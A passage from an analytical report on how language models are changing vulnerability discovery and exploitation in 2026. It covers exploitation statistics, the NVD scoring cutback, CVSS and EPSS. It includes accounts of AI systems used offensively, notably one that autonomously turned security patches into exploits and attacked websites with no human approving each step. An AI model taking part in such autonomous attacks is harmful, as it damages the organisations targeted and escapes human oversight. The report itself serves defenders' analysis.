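The largest difference is in collecting the money. In a smart contract, the exploit itself moves the funds to the thief, so the thief doesn't have to frighten a victim into paying, and no bank can reverse the transfer. The thief may still have to hide where the money came from, a cost the scan's accounts leave out. If collection had taken even 6% of revenue, GPT-5's profit would have disappeared. If it had taken half, computing would have had to be 47% cheaper for the scan to break even. If the thief had kept one cent in the dollar, which is still better than the prices Herley reported for stolen credentials, the two exploits would have brought in $37, and computing would have had to be 99% cheaper.

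For ordinary software, no public ledger records the equivalent figure. Zhang's team valued finding and fixing flaws at the rewards companies pay for reporting them, which ranged from $10 to $30,485. *BountyBench* gives the cost of running agents on the exploit tasks but assigns the exploits no dollar value of their own.

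## What attackers exploited in 2026

Security companies record which vulnerabilities in ordinary software attackers use and when they first use them, which makes it possible to test the 2025 argument. If language models have made impractical vulnerabilities profitable, attackers should have started using flaws that had gone unused for years, or flaws in programs with few users. A general rise in attacks would be weaker evidence, because attackers might be doing more of what they already did.

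### Google's count for January to August

The clearest sign of a rise in exploitation comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026). It found that 141 vulnerabilities were disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). Google's researchers attributed the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They suggested that attackers may find it easier to use language models to analyse patches and public announcements than to look for new flaws.

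Simple arithmetic gives some support to the first part of that reading. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that zero-days averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026. If those are part of the same count, the rest are N-days:

| Average per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All exploited vulnerabilities | 10.6 | 17.6 |
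| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (the remainder) | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Vulnerabilities that Google rates high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

N-days account for just over half of the rise, four of the seven extra vulnerabilities a month. Zero-days were still the majority of exploited vulnerabilities, and they were increasing too. At 11 a month, attackers would use 132 zero-days in a full year, compared with Google's totals of 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG: 90 zero-day flaws exploited in 2025 as enterprise targets grow*).

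The last row of the table fits the 2025 argument badly, because attackers seem to have moved towards flaws that are easy to exploit. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Greig that her group calls a flaw high-risk when attackers can do notable damage without overcoming any major obstacle, usually reliably and on a wide scale, which makes these the most practical vulnerabilities to exploit. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that attackers exploited 28 high-risk flaws in 2025, or 22% of all exploited vulnerabilities, and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, or 53%.

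Google's count also appears to leave out old vulnerabilities. Markovic reports that attackers exploited 0.23% of the year's disclosures. If the 141 vulnerabilities in Google's count are that 0.23%, the disclosures total about 61,000, roughly the number published in those eight months. The count would then exclude a flaw published in 2019 and first attacked in 2026. The N-days behind the rise in Google's count would be a few months old at most, and the count could not show whether attackers have returned to older vulnerabilities.

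### Attacks in which AI played a part

Google's main example is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in software from BeyondTrust that support staff use to control computers remotely. Events moved quickly:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Before disclosure | Hacktron AI, an AI research agent, finds the flaw on its own |
| Early February 2026 | The flaw becomes public |
| Within four days of disclosure | One group of attackers exploits it |
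| Within seven days of disclosure | Five more groups exploit it |

CISA added the flaw to its catalog on 13 February. The attackers stole data, gained wider access and installed more malware, including cryptocurrency miners.

In this case, researchers used the AI to look for flaws so that the maker could fix them. Google does not report that the attackers used a model. The flaw was also never impractical to exploit, since software that controls a company's computers is worth attacking even at the old price of an exploit. The case does show that defenders may have little time after a flaw is disclosed, and that AI can find the next serious flaw sooner.

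Most flaws that AI finds have not led to attacks. Garrity checked 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities and found 14 matches, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings from its programme for defenders. Garrity traced 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. He concludes that people have overhyped AI-assisted discovery relative to the evidence, and that its effect so far is "real but modest". Many of Anthropic's findings had no public entry at that point, so attackers had fewer than 23,019 to work from.

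In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group with a record of large attacks had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google concluded that the group had used a model to help find the flaw and build the exploit. According to The Next Web, Google does not believe the model was its own Gemini. Google told the software's maker, and the discovery prevented the mass attack the group had planned. Because the attack was prevented, the case shows that criminals could build such an exploit but not whether it would have been profitable.

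A campaign in late August fits the 2025 economic argument more closely. Attackers had exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages an organisation's printers, before its maker disclosed them. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that security researchers then used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, attackers who are thought to have built their exploits with models began another campaign, which hit hundreds of organisations. *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (Information Age, 2026) reports that models also compiled the lists of targets. Herley thought the effort of choosing victims would help hold attackers back, so this use of models matters at least as much as making exploits easier to build.

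Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes an AI system that Google found on a server its operator had left exposed. The system turned patches for popular web applications into exploits and used them with no person approving each step. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind on real targets. Vanderlee told Information Age that this was the first case her group had identified in which an attacker automated everything from finding the flaw to breaking into organisations.

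The server held data taken from victims, and its records suggest that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But the server also held ordinary attack scripts, so some of the data may have been taken with those instead of the system. The French websites look like the modest targets that the 2025 argument predicts, but they ran popular software, and the system worked from new patches instead of old ones. Google's finding doesn't include the number of victims or a sum of money.

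Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that AI lets smaller criminal groups do work that once required a specialist, which lowers the cost term of the value formula. Risk may partly offset this saving. Riley notes that automated attack tools leave a noisy trail when they run without restrictions, which for now makes them easier to detect, much as Heelan expected of agents on live networks.

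### What time-to-exploit figures measure

Reports of AI-driven attacks often cite the shrinking "time to exploit", the interval between a vulnerability's disclosure or patch and its first use by attackers. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average was 63 days in 2018 and has since turned negative. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* gives the latest value as minus seven days.

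An average below zero means that, on balance, attackers struck before a patch was available. Zero-days pull the average down and N-days pull it up, so it does not measure how quickly attackers build exploits from patches.

Take an invented set of ten vulnerabilities. Attackers exploit six of them 25 days before the patch and four of them 20 days after it:

average = (4 × 20 − 6 × 25) ÷ 10 = −7 days

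If every organisation installed every patch on the day it came out, the four N-day attacks would disappear and the average would fall to −25 days, which would look worse even though defenders had improved. If attackers instead learned to exploit the four N-days in five days, the average would fall to −13 days. The average can therefore fall because of faster attackers, more zero-days or better patching, so it is a poor guide to whether models have reduced the time needed to exploit N-days.

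Faster patching cannot stop the first use of a zero-day, but it can protect organisations that attackers have not yet reached. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, which companies use to share documents, before a patch was available. Help Net Security reports that three more groups exploited it after the patches shipped in late July. Attacks on PaperCut followed the same pattern in 2026, with a few early attacks and then a campaign against hundreds of organisations once the flaws were public.

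VulnCheck measures the time to exploitation from the CVE entry and reports the median, which a few extreme cases cannot pull below zero. The median for vulnerabilities newly exploited in 2024 was 192 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *768 CVEs Exploited in the Wild in 2024*. It was 120 days in 2025 and 80 in the first half of 2026. The 72-day fall from 2024 to 2025 came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the strongest models cannot explain it, although weaker ones might have contributed.

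A lower median also doesn't have to mean that anyone is working faster. The median fell partly because attackers started exploiting fewer old vulnerabilities, which have the longest intervals.

### Old vulnerabilities

VulnCheck's age data come closest to a direct test, since they cover every vulnerability with first evidence of exploitation in the period, however old its entry. There were 884 in 2025 and 495 in the first half of 2026. Halving the 2025 figures makes them comparable:

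| Time from CVE entry to first known exploitation | 2025, average per half-year | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same day or earlier | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days | 40 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days | 114 | 156 |
| 1 to 2 years | 46 | 56 |
| 2 to 4 years | 59 | 37 |
| More than 4 years | 56 | 55 |
| Total | 442 | 495 |

The growth is among vulnerabilities between a day and a year old. Those more than a year old fell from 36% of the total to 30%, and those more than two years old fell from 26% to 19%. The number more than two years old hardly changed, even though the stock of old vulnerabilities grows by tens of thousands a year. In 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine, a quarter of exploited vulnerabilities had gone more than 1,004 days (about two and three-quarter years) before attackers used them. The shift away from old vulnerabilities therefore seems to have been under way for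 at least two years.

By Garrity's comparison, early exploitation is steady, and some of the rise in the second row is a shift from the day of publication to the weeks after it. He groups vulnerabilities by when their entries appeared and finds about 200 exploited within 31 days in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

The counts in the lower half of the table fell, except for the group between one and two years old, which gained ten vulnerabilities. The counts should have risen if language models had made old vulnerabilities worth exploiting by June 2026. The drop is the best evidence that they have not done so yet, but it has two weaknesses.

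VulnCheck records when someone first noticed an attack, which can be years after the attacks began. It added new sources in 2025, and a new source can reveal many old flaws that attackers had already been using. That would inflate the 2025 counts for older flaws and make 2026 look like a decline.

The other weakness is that the data stop in June. Criminals could not buy Mythos Preview then, and GLM-5.3, the first comparable open-weight model, came out only at the end of August. The PaperCut campaign and the automated system that Google found also date from after VulnCheck's last figures. None of these counts would yet reflect a change that began in the autumn.

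Old vulnerabilities attract a lot of attack traffic, but this is not evidence that language models have made them worth exploiting. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found in its 2025 review that 32% of the most exploited vulnerabilities were over a decade old (Help Net Security, *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*). GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning and attacks across the internet, found in its *2025 Mass Internet Exploitation Report* (2025) that 40% of vulnerabilities exploited in 2024 were at least four years old. Its *2026 State of the Edge Report* (2026) counts 7.3 million sessions aimed at flaws from before 2015 in the second half of 2025, four times as many as at flaws from 2023 and 2024. One vulnerability from 1999 accounted for most of those 7.3 million sessions.

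All of these figures describe 2024 and 2025, and mostly flaws for which attackers have long had working exploits. Reusing such an exploit takes almost no effort, as Allodi and colleagues' model of the work-averse attacker assumes, and making exploits easier to build doesn't change that. The 2025 argument is about flaws that nobody had bothered to exploit. We can learn little about those from attackers who have been sending the same request to every machine on the internet since the turn of the century.

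Patching would not always help with the old flaws either. Cisco notes that 40% of the vulnerabilities most often targeted in 2025 affected end-of-life devices, which makers no longer patch. Owners have to replace these devices or cut them off from the internet.

### Rarely used software and small victims

Attackers still concentrate on internet-facing systems that give access to whole organisations. Network-edge devices were the largest category in VulnCheck's count for 2025, with 191 of 884 vulnerabilities (22%). These are the firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways that connect a company's network to the outside. Greig reports that edge and security appliances made up 14% of the vulnerabilities in Google's 2026 count. The trackers sort products differently, so the lower share does not show a decline.

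SecurityWeek reports that the flaws Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Cisco Talos found that about a quarter of its hundred most targeted vulnerabilities were in widely used frameworks and libraries. Because many other programs contain these components, a single exploit can reach victims across many industries. Attackers were still choosing flaws that affect many systems, and neither finding shows a move to programs with a few hundred users.

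Yet attackers have never exploited only popular software. The 884 vulnerabilities of 2025 affected 672 products from 518 vendors. The 245 that CISA added to its catalog that year came from only 99 vendors, so the catalog understates how much obscure software attackers already exploit.

One category, content management systems (the programs that run websites), has changed in the direction the 2025 argument predicts. These systems accounted for 163 of the 884 newly exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, or about 82 per half-year, and a third of the 495 in the first half of 2026, or about 165. That increase of about 83 is larger than the overall rise of 53 because the count for all other categories fell from about 360 to 330.

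Most of these flaws are in WordPress plugins, like the SupportCandy flaw described earlier. Plugins are a long tail of thousands of small add-ons from small developers, and the sites that use them often belong to small businesses. This is the part of the record most likely to show attackers moving towards little-used software.

Better recording could also explain the rise in exploited plugin flaws. Garrity links the growth since 2024 to three companies, Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, that began assigning CVE numbers to these flaws in bulk. The count includes only vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. Patchstack was also the first to report exploitation for 70 of the 495 vulnerabilities, more than any other source, and Wordfence was first for another 20. Either more attacks on plugins or more people recording them would produce the same figures. Comparing the installation counts of exploited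 plugins before and after 2026 would help distinguish these explanations, because attackers should target ever smaller plugins as exploits become easier to develop.

The evidence on small organisations is weaker still. Google and VulnCheck count vulnerabilities, so a flaw used against one bank counts the same as one used against ten thousand shops. Mandiant (2026) bases its figures on its own investigations of targeted attacks, and small firms are unlikely to hire it. If attackers had started extorting small businesses in large numbers, these sources would be among the last to show it.

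### More disclosures and better detection

Growth in disclosures could account for the entire rise in exploited vulnerabilities, even if exploits have not become easier to develop. In 2025 attackers exploited 127 of roughly 48,000 new vulnerabilities in Google's count, or 0.26%. At that rate, about 160 of the roughly 61,000 disclosed between January and August 2026 would have been exploited, which is more than the 141 Google found. Garrity's figures also show exploitation growing more slowly than disclosure, with newly exploited vulnerabilities up 10% from one half-year to the next and CVE entries up 45%.

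This assumes that the additional vulnerabilities are as attractive to attackers as the earlier ones, and many probably aren't. But Woollacott reports that disclosures of high-risk vulnerabilities also rose, from 131 in January to 350 in August. Attackers had more high-risk flaws to choose from, so they might have exploited more of them even if their tools hadn't changed.

AI may have caused some of that growth by helping people who look for flaws in order to fix them. Markovic reports that half of the vulnerabilities AI probably discovered let an attacker run commands on a remote machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google's researchers think this is largely because people direct the agents at infrastructure and sensitive boundaries. On this account, language models contributed to the attacks of 2026 by increasing the supply of valuable new flaws, as in the BeyondTrust case, rather than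 by making old, impractical ones worth exploiting.

Better detection is the other possible explanation, and it is hard to rule out because the trackers disagree so widely. For 2025, Google counted 127 exploited vulnerabilities, CISA added 245 to its catalog, VulnCheck listed 884, and Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* gives 446. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 239, while CISA added 82 and VulnCheck listed 495. CISA's additions therefore slowed from their 2025 pace, while VulnCheck's sped up. Because totals can differ sevenfold depending on definitions and sources, a 10% rise in one company's list is weak evidence that exploitation increased.

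VulnCheck's monthly count of newly exploited vulnerabilities rose from 56 in September 2025 to 103 in October, when the company began including attacks on its own decoy machines, and fell to 68 in November. A reader who didn't know about that change might have inferred a wave of attacks from the October increase.

The rise also began too early to be easily credited to the newest models. Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of new vulnerabilities with severity scores of 7 or more and confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. In its separate count, the number of newly exploited ones stayed at about 40 in the second quarter of 2026, the first quarter in which anyone outside Anthropic could use Mythos Preview.

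### Attackers who don't need a new exploit

Attackers still use few of the available exploits, even though exploits have become so cheap to produce. This may be partly because a shortage of exploit code was limiting attacks less than the 2025 argument implied. VulnCheck (2026) found more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers. That year, attackers were newly known to be using about 422 vulnerabilities with 2025 numbers, so about 25 had a published exploit for every one known to be in use.

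The ratio overstates the supply of usable exploits because much of the growth in exploit code came from AI-generated examples, some of which do not work or are misleading. VulnCheck also found that about a third of the vulnerabilities ransomware gangs used in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the gangs or their suppliers had built or bought their own. Attackers seem willing to build or buy an exploit for a valuable target and to ignore a free one for a low-value target. Herley's inequality predicts this when the decision to attack depends on the cost of handling each victim rather than the cost of the exploit.

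Recorded Future's analysts similarly argue that attackers choose the few vulnerabilities that affect many systems, can be exploited reliably and offer a good return, and that AI tools still work best for capable operators. The company expects models to worsen existing patching problems without fundamentally changing them, but warns that AI may make it easier to find weaknesses in old and poorly maintained software.

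Many attackers also get in without exploiting a vulnerability. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) found that exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32% of intrusions. Deceptive phone calls accounted for 11%, access left over from an earlier break-in for 10%, stolen credentials for 9% and phishing emails for 6%, according to SecurityWeek. ComplexDiscovery notes that the 32% covers only intrusions where Mandiant could identify the way in, and that IBM, using other data, put exploitation at 40% of incidents. But Cisco Talos describes attacks on identity, meaning accounts and passwords, as the "primary battleground" of 2025.

 

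Cisco Talos and Mandiant may both be right, because an attacker who gets in through an exploit usually then takes over accounts. But exploits led Mandiant's list for years before models could write them, so their lead isn't evidence that exploits have become cheaper to develop.

The 2025 argument centres on small victims, but criminals already had a cheap way into small firms through weak and stolen passwords, at least where staff reuse passwords or answer convincing messages. Cheaper exploits help attackers most against victims with good passwords and old software. Against other victims, the obstacle has more likely been turning access into money, and the attacks recorded up to November 2026 do not show how much of that work models now do.

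## Severity scores and the National Vulnerability Database's 2026 cutback

When a vulnerability is new and nobody has attacked it yet, most defenders start from its severity score. For about twenty years they could look up that score in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), regardless of the software or who had found the flaw. In April 2026 the database's operators stopped trying to cover every vulnerability.

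### How one office came to score every flaw

The CVE list began in 1999 as little more than numbers and short descriptions, so that different security products could refer to a flaw by the same name. In 2005 NIST, the US standards institute, opened the NVD, which copies every CVE entry. NVD analysts then add the type of flaw, the affected products and a severity score, work that NIST calls enrichment. Security companies built this data into their tools. When a scanner reports a "critical" flaw on a server, it has often taken from the NVD both the rating and the product list it used to identify the server as affected.

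For years, most flaws had no severity score except the NVD's. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts the scores in the CVE records themselves, without the NVD's additions. Of the roughly 19,900 records published in 2021, 58% had no score. By 2025 that share had fallen to 6%, as more software makers scored their own flaws and outside bodies filled some of the gaps. NIST still scored every flaw itself, so many had two scores, NIST's and one from the organisation that submitted the record.

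### What NIST announced on 15 April

The database's analysts had been falling behind since early 2024. NIST (2026) reported in its April notice that CVE submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog still grew. On the day of the notice, NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

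According to The Hacker News (2026), NIST now prioritizes three groups of vulnerabilities: those in CISA's KEV catalog, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in critical software as a 2021 executive order defines it. The NVD still lists all other CVEs but marks them "lowest priority", and NIST does not schedule them for analysis unless someone writes in to ask. NIST also moved the whole backlog from before March 2026 into "Not Scheduled". It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one.

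The backlog was already two years old when NIST announced the cutback, eight days after Anthropic presented Mythos Preview. Language models therefore did not cause the cutback, but they have made it much harder to reverse. At its record pace in 2025, NIST processed about 3,500 CVEs a month, which is a fifth of the 17,223 that appeared in November 2026.

NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, though it expects those to pose less risk to the system as a whole. That is reasonable triage, but the flaws it sets aside are mostly in the long tail, and the 2025 argument is that attackers will turn to these. A flaw in a booking plugin for small websites will usually meet none of the three criteria until CISA adds it to its catalog after an attack, and that catalog misses most of the attacks VulnCheck sees. Until then, the defender has only the submitter's score, which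 may be too low if the submitter is a maker protecting its reputation, or too high if it is a researcher seeking credit.

From May to November 2026, 93% of new entries in Epoch AI's data still had a severity score from some source. But the cutback means fewer flaws get a second opinion on their score or a list of affected products. Without that list, a scanner may never match a flaw to the machines that have it.

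### The volumes of 2026

The steep rise in vulnerabilities began after NIST's announcement. The CVE counts below come from Epoch AI, and the counts of Microsoft's monthly fixes from press reports:

| Month in 2026 | New CVEs | Rated high or critical | Fixed by Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 4,275 | 2,035 | |
| April | 5,649 | 2,561 | |
| July | 9,756 | 5,421 | 570 |
| August | 12,252 | 7,045 | about 620 |
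| September | 14,922 | 7,748 | about 972 |
| October | 17,001 | 8,492 | over 1,400 |
| November | 17,223 | 7,995 | 1,093 |

Forecasters underestimated the number of CVEs in 2026. FIRST had predicted 66,000 for the year, but the count passed that figure in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Later that month experts projected 96,000, as Greig reported, and the count passed that in mid-November. Epoch AI's monthly counts add up to about 109,000 by 5 December, against 47,800 in all of 2025. If December matches November, the year will end near 123,000.

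In *100.000 CVEs*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to people searching for flaws with AI. Little of this comes directly from Anthropic's programme for defenders, which VulnCheck had credited with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Changes in reporting also affect these counts. Epoch AI notes that the Linux project began issuing its own CVE numbers in 2024 and then assigned them to thousands of older bug fixes.

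Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* that Microsoft, which averaged about 100 fixes a month a year earlier, credits AI for its own increase. Its total for the year passed 5,160 in November, and about nine-tenths of those fixes came in the five months from July. In *Microsoft's Patching*, the security writer Schneier (2026) called the September record a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. Microsoft delivers most Windows fixes in one monthly update, so administrators don't have to install each one separately. They still have to test the update, and the more code it changes, the more it can break.

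Known exploitation has so far risen only about as fast as disclosure. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs that CISA had added 217 vulnerabilities to its catalog by 10 November. It had added 82 in the first half of the year, so additions rose from about 14 a month to about 31, an apparent autumn surge that the earlier counts would have missed. The number of new CVEs rose almost as fast, and in both periods CISA added about 0.23 vulnerabilities for every hundred published. Many additions are older flaws, so this ratio compares two rates and is not a share of the year's CVEs. There is no sign in these figures that attackers have become less selective.

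### Software makers that release patches more often

Oracle, which makes databases and business software, used to publish most of its security fixes four times a year. Since 28 May 2026 it has also released a smaller set of critical fixes in the months between (Oracle, 2026). In a separate notice, Oracle (2026) says it made the change because AI has sped up the discovery of flaws and made a quick response more urgent. The quarterly releases continue and include everything from the monthly ones. October's contained 1,295 patches for 1,209 CVEs, 95 of them critical, according to Kovacs (2026).

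Azul, a company that supplies versions of the Java programming platform, made a similar change in August. Mitchell (2026), in *Azul to launch monthly Java security patch updates*, reports that the company now issues security-only updates on the third Tuesday of any month in which a serious flaw needs one. The schedule also covers Java 6 and 7, old versions that some organisations still run. This matters for N-days because unpatched flaws accumulate in old installations.

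Under a quarterly schedule, a fix finished the day after a release could wait three months to ship. A monthly schedule cuts that wait to one month, but it does not shorten the patch gap, and it gives attackers fresh patches to study twelve times a year instead of four. Customers who install each release promptly benefit. Customers with one maintenance window a quarter may be worse off, because critical fixes are now public for longer before they can install them.

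### How much difficulty counts in a score

An obvious criticism of severity scores is that they treat the difficulty of an attack as a fixed property of the flaw. Version 3.1 of the scoring system, released in 2019 and still widely used, rates attack complexity as high when the attacker must invest a "measurable amount of effort" in preparing or carrying out the attack. The current version, 4.0, ties the rating more closely to built-in protections. Neither version puts a date on the rating. A flaw scored in 2019 keeps a rating based on what people could do then.

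NIST's new policy makes such corrections less likely, because the agency will reanalyse an entry only when it learns of a modification that materially affects the entry's data. If a model makes an exploit a hundred times cheaper, nobody edits the CVE entry, so the policy doesn't trigger a reanalysis.

The formula shows how much an outdated judgement of difficulty can distort the result. In version 3.1, each exploitability metric has a numerical weight, and the weights multiply:

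exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Low complexity has a weight of 0.77 and high complexity 0.44. The formula then adds a separate figure for impact, which is at most about 5.9 when the damage stays within one system, and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. For a flaw that gives the attacker complete control, the scores are:

| Where the attacker starts | Complexity high | Complexity low |
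| --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere on the network, with no account | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| An ordinary account on the machine | 7.0 | 7.8 |

If models removed the difficulty altogether, the first flaw would gain 1.7 points and the second 0.8. The first would move from high to critical, which could shorten its deadline in many organisations. The second, the type that Anthropic tested on Windows, would stay in the same band. Easier exploitation therefore distorts severity scores less than it distorts Microsoft's exploitability labels, which rest largely on the work an exploit takes, because the scores have never given difficulty much weight.

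Most of the other metrics describe things that an attacker's budget does not change. A flaw that requires plugging a cable into the machine stays out of reach of an attacker on another continent, however good the model. The damage a flaw permits depends on what the program can do and what data it holds. A requirement for user interaction is a weaker obstacle. Someone still has to open the file, but a model can write a convincing message to each of ten thousand people. A requirement for privileges remains an obstacle unless the attacker has a second flaw that supplies them.

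### Flaws scored one at a time

Analysts score each vulnerability separately, but attackers can combine them. For example, one flaw lets someone with an ordinary account take control of a machine, but only if they first learn where the operating system keeps its code in memory. It scores 7.0. A second flaw only reveals a little information to someone with an account, and scores 3.3, which is low. If the second flaw reveals the location the first one requires, the pair behaves like a single flaw scored 7.8. An administrator who sorts by score would fix the second flaw last, if ever.

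Mythos Preview built several of its Linux exploits from such pairs. Combining flaws used to take a specialist who knew both well, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of flaws. A system with 50 unpatched flaws has 1,225 possible pairs. Nearly all of them are useless, and no expert would check them one by one, but an automated search can still be worthwhile if each pair costs little to check.

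FIRST's guidance for version 3.1 allows an analyst to score a chain of flaws as one attack, but the analyst must already know about the chain, and the published ratings belong to single CVEs. A better defence of the existing practice is that a chain fails if any link is missing. An administrator who fixes every flaw scored 7.0 or more will break the example chain above without touching the minor flaw. That administrator would miss chains made entirely of low and medium flaws, and no published count shows how common those are.

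Microsoft's November release contained a case where a middling score hid the importance of a flaw. Of its 1,093 vulnerabilities, Microsoft knew of attacks on just one, a flaw in the email program Outlook with a score of 6.5, while it rated 63 others critical. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, reports that the flaw could disclose sign-in information that an attacker could use to impersonate the victim. The direct harm is a leak, which explains the medium rating. What the attacker does next with a working identity falls outside the score. (A researcher had found the flaw using Claude.)

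### Language models as scorers

A language model might be able to score software flaws for NIST if the institute cannot score 17,000 a month by hand. In August, NIST asked for public comments on modernising the database for AI-driven vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

*From Description to Score* (2025) tested how well six general-purpose models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, do the job from the text descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs. Rather than a score, the researchers asked each model for the eight base metrics of version 3.1: the four in the formula above, three for impact (on confidentiality, integrity and availability) and one for whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. They had first compared prompts containing zero, two, five or ten examples, using 6,000 entries from 2024.

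The models beat a simple baseline by a wide margin on some metrics, such as availability impact, but by much less on attack complexity. GPT-5 was the most precise. The models tended to make mistakes on the same entries, so combining their answers helped only a little. The researchers attribute many of the errors to the descriptions, which often omit necessary context or are ambiguous.

This pattern is a problem for repairing the scores automatically. Readers can usually learn from a flaw's description that an attacker can crash the program, which is enough to rate the effect on availability, but they rarely learn what stands in the attacker's way. Analysts also rate attack complexity as low for the great majority of flaws, so a program that always output "low" would be right most of the time but wrong about the hard-to-exploit flaws that matter here.

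Errors in individual metrics add up. If a model got each of the eight metrics right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right for only 43% of flaws. A wrong answer on attack complexity alone can turn a 9.8 into an 8.1. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), researchers wrote a calculator for the formula and confirmed that it reproduced the NVD's score for all 86,870 CVEs in their data, so any wrong score had to come from a wrong metric. They also warn that the CVE list contains many near-identical descriptions, sometimes published months apart. A model trained on one and tested on another will look more capable than it is.

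Both studies treat the NVD's ratings as the correct answers. Since analysts disagree about the same flaw, a model that matches the NVD has learned how one office rates flaws, and that office now produces fewer new ratings to learn from. Today's models are stronger than any of the six in the first study and could read the patch and source code as well as the description. Xiao and colleagues' test suggests a more direct way to measure attack complexity, by having a strong model try to build the exploit and recording the cost. At the $2,000 per Windows exploit that Anthropic measured, this would be far too expensive for every CVE but affordable for a few hundred.

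### Severity is not risk

Defenders of the scoring system reply that its base score was only meant to measure severity. FIRST leaves it to users to work out the risk by adding how likely an attack is and what they stand to lose. Version 4.0 has a separate metric for whether a flaw is under attack, has a public demonstration, or has neither. If nobody fills it in, the score is calculated as if the flaw were under attack.

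That default answers much of the complaint about the drop in the effort attackers need. A base score already assumes that attackers have a working exploit, so it remains valid when exploits become easier to build, and its assumption is true more often. Defenders who used the base score unadjusted were over-cautious when most exploits were never built, and they would be less so now.

The scores also give people a common way to talk about a flaw. When a software maker publishes a score of 9.8, a hospital in another country will understand it on the day of disclosure, without reading the code and before anyone has recorded an attack. Contracts and regulations depend on this. Under the payment-card industry's security standard, for example, a company generally fails its external scan if the scan finds a flaw scored 4.0 or higher.

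However, fixed thresholds create more patching work as more flaws meet them. In November, 87% of new CVEs scored 4.0 or higher. Half of the CVEs published in 2026, about 54,700 flaws, rate as high or critical, up from 41% in 2025. Even if all 217 of CISA's additions were among them, only about one in 250 would be known to be exploited.

Some official bodies have already moved away from lists ordered by severity. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that CISA ended its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities on 28 September, after a directive told US agencies to set priorities by real-world risk. NIST used evidence of exploitation and the importance of the software to decide which flaws its own analysts should score first, although it could have used the severity scores that submitters had already supplied.

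## Forecasting which vulnerabilities will be exploited

The main alternative to ranking vulnerabilities by severity is to rank them by the chance of an attack, which the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates. In April 2026, Anthropic recommended EPSS for sorting the growing number of AI-discovered vulnerabilities (CSO Online, 2026). It advised patching everything in the KEV catalog first and then everything above a chosen EPSS probability, as quoted in *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* by Empirical Security, the company that generates the scores. Some security leaders objected that EPSS relies on lagging data, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic Bets on EPSS for the Coming Bug Surge*. The objection matters here because EPSS learns from attacks that largely took place when exploits took more work to develop.

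### What EPSS learns from

EPSS's developers train it on dated records of attacks from decoy machines, network sensors and security software on individual computers, according to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*. An attempt counts whether or not it succeeds, so a flaw can score highly because automated scripts keep trying to exploit it on machines that don't have it.

This definition of exploitation is much broader than CISA's or VulnCheck's. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reported in March 2025 that the developers were seeing exploitation attempts against about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month, more than twice the number on VulnCheck's whole list.

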